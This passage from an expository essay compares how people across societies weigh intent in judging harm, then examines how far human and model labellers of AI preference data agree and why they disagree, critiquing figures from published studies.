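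The Indo-Fijian results are a problem for the idea that concern with intent is especially Western. Like the Yasawans, Indo-Fijians rely heavily on their families, but they separated deliberate from accidental harm twice as sharply as the North Americans did. McNamara and colleagues warn that people in different societies may use rating scales differently, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Still, a general contrast between individualistic and community-minded societies cannot easily explain why two community-minded groups in the same country were at opposite extremes.

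A further experiment tested whether drawing Yasawans' attention to thoughts could lead them to give more weight to intent. Before hearing a story, 72 Yasawans listed either thoughts or actions that God or their ancestors' spirits would want or not want from them. After listing thoughts, they rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than after listing actions, and nearly one point more deserving of punishment. Their ratings of accidents hardly changed. The same exercise had no clear effect on 132 Canadian students.

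McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans usually pay less attention to thoughts but can easily take them into account. But the exercise also asked whether God or the spirits could punish people for their thoughts, so it may instead have reminded participants that bad thoughts deserve punishment. In that case, participants would have noticed the intention all along, and the exercise would have changed how much they thought it should count.

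Someone who judges an accident harshly may still be considering the person's state of mind. Barrett and Saxe point out that people who depend on scarce water may think that putting anything into a shared well is reckless. They may accept that the man believed the insecticide was safe but blame him for not making sure. In Los Angeles, where few people depend on a shared well, the same belief may seem an innocent mistake. Two observers can therefore attribute the same belief to him and generally give beliefs the same weight, yet disagree about whether this one was reasonable.

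### Families, feuds and strict liability

Curtin and colleagues think intent matters less where family ties largely determine people's lives. They call the extent of this influence kinship intensity. An ethnographer from each of the ten field sites answered questions such as whether people there live in extended families, belong to clans or prefer to marry their cousins, and three coders turned the answers into a score.

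People tended to care more about intent in societies with lower kinship intensity scores. In a society with average kinship intensity, people rated deliberate theft 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than accidental theft. The researchers' model predicts a gap of about 1.47 in a society one standard deviation below the average in kinship intensity and 0.41 in a society one standard deviation above it. The pattern was weaker for the blow to the face and the poisoned well, and for the food taboo it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

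Ten societies are very few for this purpose. Los Angeles differs from a Fijian village in many other ways, and Curtin and colleagues acknowledge that one of these may be the real cause. They also modeled the effect of intent as varying between societies only with kinship, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow. The societies with the highest scores also do not fit the theory equally well. Curtin and colleagues say that both the Yasawans and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea judged deliberate and accidental harms similarly, but the gap they report for the Sursurunga is 0.85 standard deviations, more than ten times the Yasawan gap and over half the Los Angeles gap.

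One of their proposed explanations is that observers disagree about intent. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. His own clan is certain it was an accident, the victim's clan is certain it was murder, and there is nobody neutral to decide. If the compensation is the same in either case, the clans can settle the matter without agreeing about what the killer intended. Some societies may give intent little weight because observers with opposing loyalties see different intentions, as the American students did when they watched their colleges play football. The available data cannot test this explanation, but if it is right, people can have good reasons for not using attributions they are able to make.

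Rules that hold people liable regardless of intent, which lawyers call strict liability, are common in the ethnographic record. Curtin and colleagues searched descriptions of 146 societies and found enough information to classify 38. Of these, 16 clearly had strict liability for at least some harms, 10 were intermediate and 12 did not have it. Three quarters of the cases involved a death, so they provide little evidence of how people judge lesser harms. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was more intensive, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true relationship could be the opposite.

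The classification also obscures some of the attention that societies pay to intent. Curtin and colleagues count the Northern Paiute of the western United States among the societies with strict liability because families demanded payment even for an accidental killing. But the ethnographer they quote adds that families were more likely to accept payment for an accident than for a murder. Intent evidently mattered to these families, since they would take payment for an accident but might want revenge for a murder.

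### Whether culture or context matters more

Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about mental states. In their view, people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others, and these situations are often similar across societies. Barrett had led the ten-society study, so the argument partly reinterprets his own results.

Many people in Madagascar believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015) show in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that the same people understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. According to Barrett and Saxe, someone who kills a neighbour's chicken by accident apologises and replaces it, but someone who does it on purpose must face a village assembly and pay extra. An anthropologist who asked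 only about incest would get a misleading impression of how Malagasy people think.

How much intent matters also depends on the purpose of the judgement. Enga village courts in Papua New Guinea try to restore peace, and relatives usually help pay compensation whatever the offender intended. The courts hand over serious or repeat offenders to the formal justice system, which requires evidence of intent. Americans make a similar distinction when they order a company to compensate an accident victim but reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. They also ignore intentions when they fine a driver who did not notice the speed limit.

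Barrett and Saxe conclude from figures in the ten-society study that context matters much more than a society's general attitude to intentions. In the study's statistical model, the interaction between society and scenario had a variance of 0.64, compared with 0.26 for the interaction between society and intent. They write that the interaction with scenario explains "about twice as much variance".

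The comparison does not show this, because the 0.64 measures how far societies differed in which acts they considered serious, not in how they treated intentions. If people in one society thought theft terrible and food taboos trivial, and people in another thought the opposite, the figure would be large even if everyone gave intent the same weight.

Two other figures are more relevant. The effect of intent had a variance of 0.25 between scenarios, almost the same as the 0.26 between societies. In a further model, a variance of 0.23 came from particular combinations of society, scenario and intent, such as a society where intent mattered for theft but not for poisoning. Together they come to 0.48, nearly twice the variance between societies, so Barrett and Saxe may still be right that context matters more. But the sum is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models, and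 all of them are uncertain because there were just four scenarios.

Their other main claim is that no society in the study ignored mental states throughout. Part of the evidence is that all nine societies with data on excuses accepted self-defence and necessity. Curtin and colleagues note that nobody collected these data from the Himba, but the claim still holds for them because intent affected their judgements in at least one of the other stories. For Yasawa, the ten-society study's only evidence is that people accepted excuses that a bystander could check. McNamara and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that Yasawans judged deliberate harm worse than accidental harm.

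The dispute affects how engineers would correct a machine that learned about blame in one society and then worked in another. If societies differed only in how much they cared about intent in general, engineers could make one adjustment for each society. If the differences depend on the act, the relationship between the people and the purpose of the judgement, engineers would have to learn the local pattern for each kind of case. The theft story suggests that they would have to do this, because the weight given to intent varied about three times as much between societies for theft as for poisoning, and hardly varied for the food taboo.

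### Observers from different societies, one target

None of these studies measured how far observers from different societies agree about what a particular person wants. Barrett and colleagues asked every participant whether the act was intentional, but mainly to check how people had understood the stories, which stated or strongly hinted at what the person knew or wanted. Gendron and colleagues let participants describe faces freely, but the people in the photographs were posing, so there was no real feeling to identify. Robbins and colleagues presented people in eight cultures with a story about a chairman who does not care about the environment, but even that story stated his thoughts.

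Differences between group averages don't show how often individuals agree. Suppose that 80% of observers in one society think the man at the market took the bag by mistake, and 60% of observers in another think so. Two observers from the first society would agree 68% of the time, two from the second 52% of the time, and one from each 56% of the time. People in the second society would therefore agree slightly more often with someone from the first than with each other, even though the two societies differ on average.

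Researchers could measure agreement about intentions across cultures by filming people in several societies as they go about their day and asking each of them afterwards what they had been trying to do. Observers from all of the societies would then watch every film and say in their own words what the person wanted, before seeing any list of options. The results would show how often observers agree within and between societies, and whether people judge members of their own society more accurately. Translation would remain a problem, especially from a language like Hadzane, which has few words for mental states. Comparing observers' predictions of what the person will do next would partly avoid it, because a Hadza observer and an American could both point to the path they think the person will take.

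## How often labellers of AI answers agree

Developers of language models collect far more preference judgements than psychologists or anthropologists do. One public collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers 40,476 comparisons between AI answers. Developers use these judgements to train models to learn what people want. If the labellers, the people who make the judgements, disagree, it is unclear what a model should learn.

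### From a label to a score

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers usually hire a data company, agree on detailed written instructions and receive the labels in weekly batches. The labeller sees a question with two answers and marks a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales have a middle point for ties, while others force a choice. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The preferred answer may still be poor, since both can be wrong.

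A reward model learns from these labels to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. The labeller chooses A 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 88% of the time if A scores 2 points higher.

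During training, the developers adjust the reward model to make the labels they received as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit is to score A about 1 point higher than B. A smaller gap would make the 73 votes for A less probable, and a larger gap would make the 27 votes for B less probable. Most pairs get only a few labels, so the reward model also has to learn from similar answers. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

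This is the formula that described the student choosing between two paths, with β = 1 and scores in place of walking times. It therefore contains the same normative assumption, that people usually choose what they value more and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. The reward model scores A 1 point above B whether all 100 people slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake, or 73 of them strongly prefer A and 27 strongly prefer B.

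Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a choice of A or B before training. This probably loses some useful information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. When they had first called an answer much better, they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better.

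### Whose preference a label records

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell their parents that they have dropped out of university, and labellers must choose between a brisk answer and a gentle one. A labeller who likes brisk advice may choose the brisk answer. Another may notice that the user sounds frightened and choose the gentle one. A third, told to favour short answers, may choose whichever is shorter without thinking about anyone's wishes. Only a labeller who considers what this user wants is attributing a preference to the user.

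Labellers in published studies make different kinds of judgement. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive themselves. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models that score legal answers, people applied a written rubric.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes a dataset, UPHELD, in which people judged whether an AI's next turn in a conversation was reasonable. Labellers were advised to imagine being the user and ask themselves whether they would be happy with the reply. Labellers who follow this advice may use their own taste to guess the user's, as relatives often do when they predict a patient's wishes.

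Another dataset, *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), requires labellers to think about the minds of fictional characters. They compared replies that AI models wrote while playing a character. In one scene, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets a former colleague, Jamie, whose employer is cutting staff. The model playing Alex first writes down what the characters feel and want, then replies. Under the guidelines, an analysis that clearly misreads a character loses the comparison, so labellers have to work out for themselves what Jamie is feeling. They must also judge the reply by other rules, such as one against compromises that make a character look weak.

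Lambert also asks whether people should label the answers to their own questions. They know what they wanted, so their labels would be self-reports, but they may favour answers that flatter them.

### Published agreement rates

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives 60% to 75% as the usual range of agreement, citing earlier papers that include Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI. If labellers pick each of two options equally often, this range corresponds to a kappa of 0.2 to 0.5. In the paper's own test, three doctoral students compared pairs of AI answers to 300 Chinese-language questions on university subjects, and agreed more often than this usual range.

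Newer studies cover a wide range of material. Labellers compared long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), graphic designs in *TASTE* (2026), the persuasiveness of arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), and reasoning paths in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset from 2024 in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. The table sets these studies beside the ones above:

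| Material | Labellers | Possible answers | Year | Two agree | All agree | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | People using a rubric | Which is better | 2026 | About 80% | – | – |
| Answers on university subjects | 3 doctoral students | A, B or tie | 2025 | 77–80% | – | – |
| Reasoning paths | 3 annotators | A, B or two kinds of tie | 2026 | 78% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Research reports | 3 experts | A or B | 2026 | 71% | 58% | 0.41 |
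| Graphic designs | 5 designers | A or B | 2026 | 58% | 17% | 0.15 |
| Role-play replies | 3 trained annotators | A, B, both good or both poor | 2026 | 57% | 39% | About 0.3 |
| Arguments | Survey participants | A or B | 2026 | 56% | – | 0.12 |
| General AI answers (MultiPref) | 2 experts | Five-point scale | 2024 | 50% | – | – |
| Next turns in a conversation (UPHELD) | 5 annotators | Ratings of one AI turn | 2026 | – | About 25% | 0.33 |

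The pairwise figures for reasoning paths, designs and role-play are calculated from the published vote splits, as are the chance-corrected figures for designs and role-play.

The format of the answers explains some of the spread. Two experts who agree half the time on a five-point scale are doing better than chance, but two people choosing between A and B would agree that often by guessing. Unanimity among five people is also hard to reach. If three quarters of labellers favoured the same side of every two-way question, all five would agree on only 24% of the questions. The UPHELD labellers also had more than two options for some of their ratings, and they compared an AI's turn with a human writer's for content and style, so the 25% is not a rate of agreement about which answer is better.

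Wang and colleagues compare their 39% rate of unanimity with the 6% they would expect if three annotators guessed evenly among four labels. But the annotators chose A or B in 83% of their votes. Three people guessing at those rates would be unanimous about 14% of the time, so the annotators agreed more often than chance would predict, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests. The team also removed the labels of annotators who failed too many expert reviews. This may have removed careless work, but it also favours people who judge as the reviewers do.

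*TASTE* reports that a designer sided with the panel's majority 74% of the time on average, and treats this as a ceiling for models that imitate people. But five people voting by coin toss would side with their own majority 69% of the time on average. The 58% in the table, which comes from the same votes, better shows how little two designers agree.

Agreement depends on which answers are compared, as much as it did on the choice of photographs and films. Jin and colleagues drew answers from 65 language models, the largest with over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, so many of their pairs probably had one answer that was obviously worse. Agreement on the research reports also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

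Quality checks can also raise agreement after people have finished labelling. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for ratings of helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the data company had at least two people review every annotation. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reports 0.890. Both use a kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a difference of four. The 0.890 therefore can't be compared with the 0.41 for research reports.

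Two labellers can also agree with each other but disagree with another pair. Jha looked at 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Random error could account for much of this. If all four people applied the same standard and each got 84% of pairs right, the two groups would choose opposite winners in about 7% of such cases.

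When their judgements were averaged over all comparisons, the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref ranked the six models in the same order. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching from one group to the other would change the order 86% of the time. Even a stable ranking would do little to reassure someone training a reward model, because reward models learn from the individual comparisons.

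### Three ways to reach 73%

Suppose labellers choose between A and B, both answers are equally common, and two labellers agree 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.46. At least three quite different situations could produce these figures:

| What the labellers do | Two agree | A labeller agrees with their own earlier label | Five all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries to identify the truly better answer and succeeds 84% of the time | 73% | 73% | 42% |
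| Everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% | 49% |
| A steady 16% of people always prefer the opposite of what the other 84% prefer | 73% | 100% | 42% |

If every labeller is 84% accurate, two labellers agree 73% of the time, because they are both right with probability 0.84² and both wrong with probability 0.16². Agreement is also 73% if a steady minority of 16% prefers the opposite answer, because two random people agree only when they belong to the same group. If labellers guess on unclear pairs, they agree on the 46% of pairs that are clear and on half of the other 54%, which again gives 73%.

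A developer would have to respond differently in each case. If labellers are making random errors, more labels will help, and the majority of three will be right 93% of the time. If they are guessing because the answers are equally good, more labels will only confirm that neither is better. If there is a steady minority, a majority vote will pick the wrong answer for about one person in six, however many labels the developer buys. Random error and a steady minority have the same effect on the reward model, since both produce an 84% majority for one answer and lead to scores about 1.7 points apart.

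Adding a third labeller does not help to show whether people who disagree are guessing, making random errors or split between a majority and a steady minority. When there are only two possible answers, pairwise agreement determines how often three labellers are unanimous, which is 60% of the time in all three situations. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71% of the time in pairs and 58% of the time in threes, which is consistent with any of the three. The paper nevertheless describes 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. That is true only if the experts were guessing whenever they disagreed. If they were making random errors or had a steady minority, a model that learned the majority view could match a single expert about 83% of the time.

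When five people label each pair, the way their votes split can reveal guessing. *TASTE* reports votes of 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. If the designers had agreed on some pairs and tossed coins over the rest, 58% agreement between any two designers would produce splits of about 21%, 27% and 53%. If about 70% of designers leaned the same way on every pair, the splits would be 16%, 39% and 45%, much closer to the real votes. Most pairs therefore seem to have had a favourite design, but the votes don't show whether the dissenters had different taste or judged carelessly.

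To measure how consistent each person is, researchers have to ask the same people again. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side in 68% of their repeated comparisons, whereas people with perfectly steady tastes would have done so every time. Some disagreement between people on questions like these must therefore come from individuals whose own answers vary. The 68% figure has a margin of at least 11 points either way, and some participants may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. Labellers who follow a detailed rubric could also be more consistent than people reporting what they like.

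### When language models do the judging

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use language models to compare answers instead. The models in Jin and colleagues' study, which date from 2023 and 2024, agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs. They agreed with the doctoral students on 74% to 90%, while the students agreed with each other on 77% to 80%.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without capturing any one person's preferences especially well. In the example where each labeller is 84% accurate, a model that always picked the better answer would agree with each labeller 84% of the time, while two labellers would agree only 73% of the time. For the arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. The fair comparison is with the 65% of people who agreed with that majority, which puts the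 model 7 percentage points ahead. Comparing it with the 56% agreement between two individuals would overstate its lead as 16 points.

How often models agree with human labels varies by task. For replies to people with dementia, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found that a model's label matched the majority of three raters on 81% of 400 pairs. In the role-play study by Wang and colleagues, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched only 43% to 45% of 152 expert-checked labels, while human annotators matched 84%.

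That 84% can't be typical of the whole role-play dataset, where two annotators agreed with each other 57% of the time. If each had matched the expert label 84% of the time, they would have agreed at least 67% of the time. The 152 cases were probably easier than average for people, which makes the models' poor results harder to excuse.

Models tend to match people best when people agree with each other. In UPHELD, a model judge that answered yes or no matched the most common human rating 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but 76% when only two of the five agreed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human labels for each pair of answers, also found that models' scores followed human ratings less closely when people disagreed or the answers were similar in quality. A high overall match may therefore come mostly from the easy cases.

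Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because they learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had judged each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and they were right on about 91% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%.

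The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same items is 5.8. On a benchmark of preferences between AI answers, the nine models counted as 2.0 votes. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share fewer errors or more.

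*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors on a medical benchmark. When another automatic judge made a mistake, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the 28% expected if the errors had been independent.

Unanimity among models may still help identify clearer cases. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three models' verdicts matched the human consensus on 77% of pairs when the models were unanimous and 58% when they split. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the difference could be due to chance.

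Four model judges in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) agreed on 84% of their labels for whether an answer was faithful to its sources. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.4 because 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported". In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues found that pairs of models using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" disagreed on 10% to 20% of answers about drugs and weapons, even when both models came from the same family.

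A model's preference between two answers may change with the order in which they are shown. Jha showed three model judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, and they reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of the pairs. When Jha kept only the pairs on which a judge was consistent, all three judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who reports that a model agrees with people should therefore say which people.

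## Why labellers of AI answers disagree

Two labellers may prefer different answers because the user's request was unclear, because they value different things, because one of them has no settled view, or because of how they were asked. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement into those that come from the data, the task and the labellers, and notes that they interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read the same vague request in consistently different ways.

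Developers need to know why labellers disagree in order to choose the right remedy. Clearer instructions can make two labellers agree more often, but hiring more labellers can at best make the majority verdict steadier. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes and unclear guidelines, which developers can usually fix, from disagreement that arises because a task requires people to use their own beliefs.

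### Unclear requests and matters of style

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose requests come mainly from real users. They counted a pair of answers as divided if labellers preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

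| Class | What the labellers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What an unclear request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Saying that the AI is unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
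| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

Labellers can disagree about which answer is better when a request contains little evidence of what the user intended. For example, one user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, as robust and scalable. The other displayed a PostgreSQL command prompt and asked what to do next. A labeller who thinks the user wants a description will prefer the first answer, while one who thinks the user wants to practise database commands will prefer the second.

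In some of the style categories, labellers also have to guess about the user. Another user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted it explained. To choose between a more technical and a simpler explanation, a labeller has to guess how much physics the user knows. By contrast, two labellers who both understand a request for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" can still prefer different poems.

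Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not labellers' errors. Their ten categories can't establish this, because all of them describe the request or the answers and none covers a labeller who misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. Most pairs of answers also differ somewhat in length, even when everyone agrees on them, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused a disagreement. The causes are themselves attributions, and the three researchers who made them agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets.

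Better instructions would raise agreement about unclear requests and style. A developer could tell labellers to favour the shorter of two equally correct answers, or to prefer an answer that asks what the user meant. But labellers who apply the same rule may still all be wrong about what the PostgreSQL user wanted. Adding more labellers wouldn't help, because only the user has the missing information.

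### What reward models learn from a divided vote

A reward model could in principle learn which pairs divide people and give the two answers in those pairs similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, after combining each pair's labels into a single verdict. The gap between its scores for the two answers averaged 1.57 points when the labellers agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers.

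The researchers also tested whether the gap between scores could identify divided pairs. If it could, the gap would usually be smaller for a divided pair than for a pair on which the labellers agreed. With ordinary reward models, including two large published ones, it was smaller only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance.

Models have trouble recognising which pairs of answers divide labellers, partly because developers often train them on the majority's choice, which makes a three-to-one vote look the same as a four-to-none vote. Training on every label did not help, however, perhaps because it is difficult to predict from the text alone whether a new pair will divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with models that predict both the average opinion and how widely opinions will vary. Even the best of these identified the divided pair in only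 62% of comparisons on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

A language model used as a judge also did not detect divided opinion. It chose a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. In a related test with unclear requests, a judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user to clarify. Developers who rely on such scores may therefore discourage a model from asking users what they mean.

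### Values and backgrounds

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants chose what to talk about, often picking controversial topics or personal values, as the researchers had suggested. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a sliding scale. Because participants rated answers to their own messages, they did not have to guess what another user wanted.

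The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven places in Africa, and a third fell four places in the United States. These shifts probably overstate the differences in taste. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people were very noisy, so chance alone should produce some differences between regions. People in different regions also asked about different subjects, and a model may handle some subjects better than others. Americans, for instance, asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

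To separate the effect of personal taste from that of topic, the researchers looked for people who had asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Individuals' preferences still differed when the question was held constant. In the sample chosen to represent the US population, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance.

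A newer survey used the same answers for everyone. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had written or selected to express different values. One set of answers ranged from traditional and religious to secular, and another from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing personal freedom.

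In all five countries, people's average choices centred on the balanced answers but varied widely from person to person. The researchers also scored the answers that 21 language models gave to the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and personal-freedom sides. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range, and the rest leaned further towards tradition or security than any model did.

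Chance accounts for some of the variation between people. If the requests were divided evenly between the two sets of values, each person's score on either set came from about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three prepared answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 59% therefore probably overestimates the share of people who consistently want something the models don't offer.

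The survey also suggests why so much of the disagreement that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied is about style. Developers usually create the answers for labellers to compare by sampling from one or more models. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer. If every answer to a message about a bereavement is secular, then religious and secular labellers have no chance to disagree about religion, but they can still disagree about length. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, so labellers who compare answers produced this way may well agree less than those in earlier datasets.

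In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. Most requests were borderline by design. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The raters' characteristics, including their education, politics, moral values and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

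The share rose to 6.9% when the researchers also considered combinations of characteristics, such as politics together with experience of abuse. This figure is probably inflated, because a model with 24 predictors chosen from a longer list will fit 100 people partly by luck. As Li, Mire and colleagues point out, characteristics of raters can't explain why one request is worse than another, which limits how large the share could be. Even so, as with the videos of the protest and the police chase, background shifts the average answer but predicts any individual's answer poorly.

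Neither more labellers nor clearer wording would remove disagreements about values. If a developer told labellers to apply the company's policy on harmful requests instead of their own judgement, they would agree more often, but their labels would no longer record what they value. A larger and more varied group would show how large the split is. Recruiting labellers with similar backgrounds would probably raise agreement only slightly, since background explains so little of the disagreement.

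### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave quite different answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens when people label AI answers, and that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with cases from PRISM in which the same person had scored an identical answer to an identical message more than once:

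| Type | What the labeller does | Scores given by one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having any preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the answer or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the question | 4 |
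| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may not be fully formed | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | 1 |

The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the table does not show that over half of all labels are non-attitudes. The cases came from a larger set of 683 nearly identical pairs, and in about 80% of those pairs the scores were less than 15 points apart.

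Ghafouri and colleagues also could not observe what anyone was thinking. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly because they could see no reason to care about the answer, and they put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries in that category. But the scores for greetings may have depended on the other answers shown, because PRISM's participants scored answers side by side. A friendly "Hi there!" might get 100 next to a clumsy reply and 50 next to a better one.

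Their second test used seven pairs of similar requests from *PluriHarms*. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning, but 16.7% of the ratings of those three pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. No obvious principle justifies both scores. Another of the three pairs is less clearly equivalent. One request was for an explanation of how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, and the other was for detailed steps. A careful rater could consider the second more dangerous.

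Two figures in the paper overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters from *PluriHarms*. The paper claims that this reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

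The paper's appendix also gives a lower count of reversed verdicts. In simulations with panels of five raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests (11%). Panels drawn from the less consistent half differed on 11. Together, the counts total 28, or 18.7% of the requests, so the published figure may combine them.

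The analysis's measure of consistency is also doubtful. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme with how much they vary within random sets of requests. Suppose one request asks which household objects to keep away from a patient who may self-harm, and another asks for ways to self-harm. A rater who gives both requests 90 because the subject is alarming will look more consistent than one who gives them 20 and 90, although the second rater has paid more attention to what each requester wants. This could explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher on average.

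When labellers' answers really are unstable, the best remedy depends on the cause. Better instructions and attention checks should reduce misreadings, and telling labellers which considerations matter may steady preferences formed on the spot. Adding more labellers would average out random answers, but a stable average means little if nobody had a preference. In that case, a developer could leave out the question or let labellers say they have no preference.

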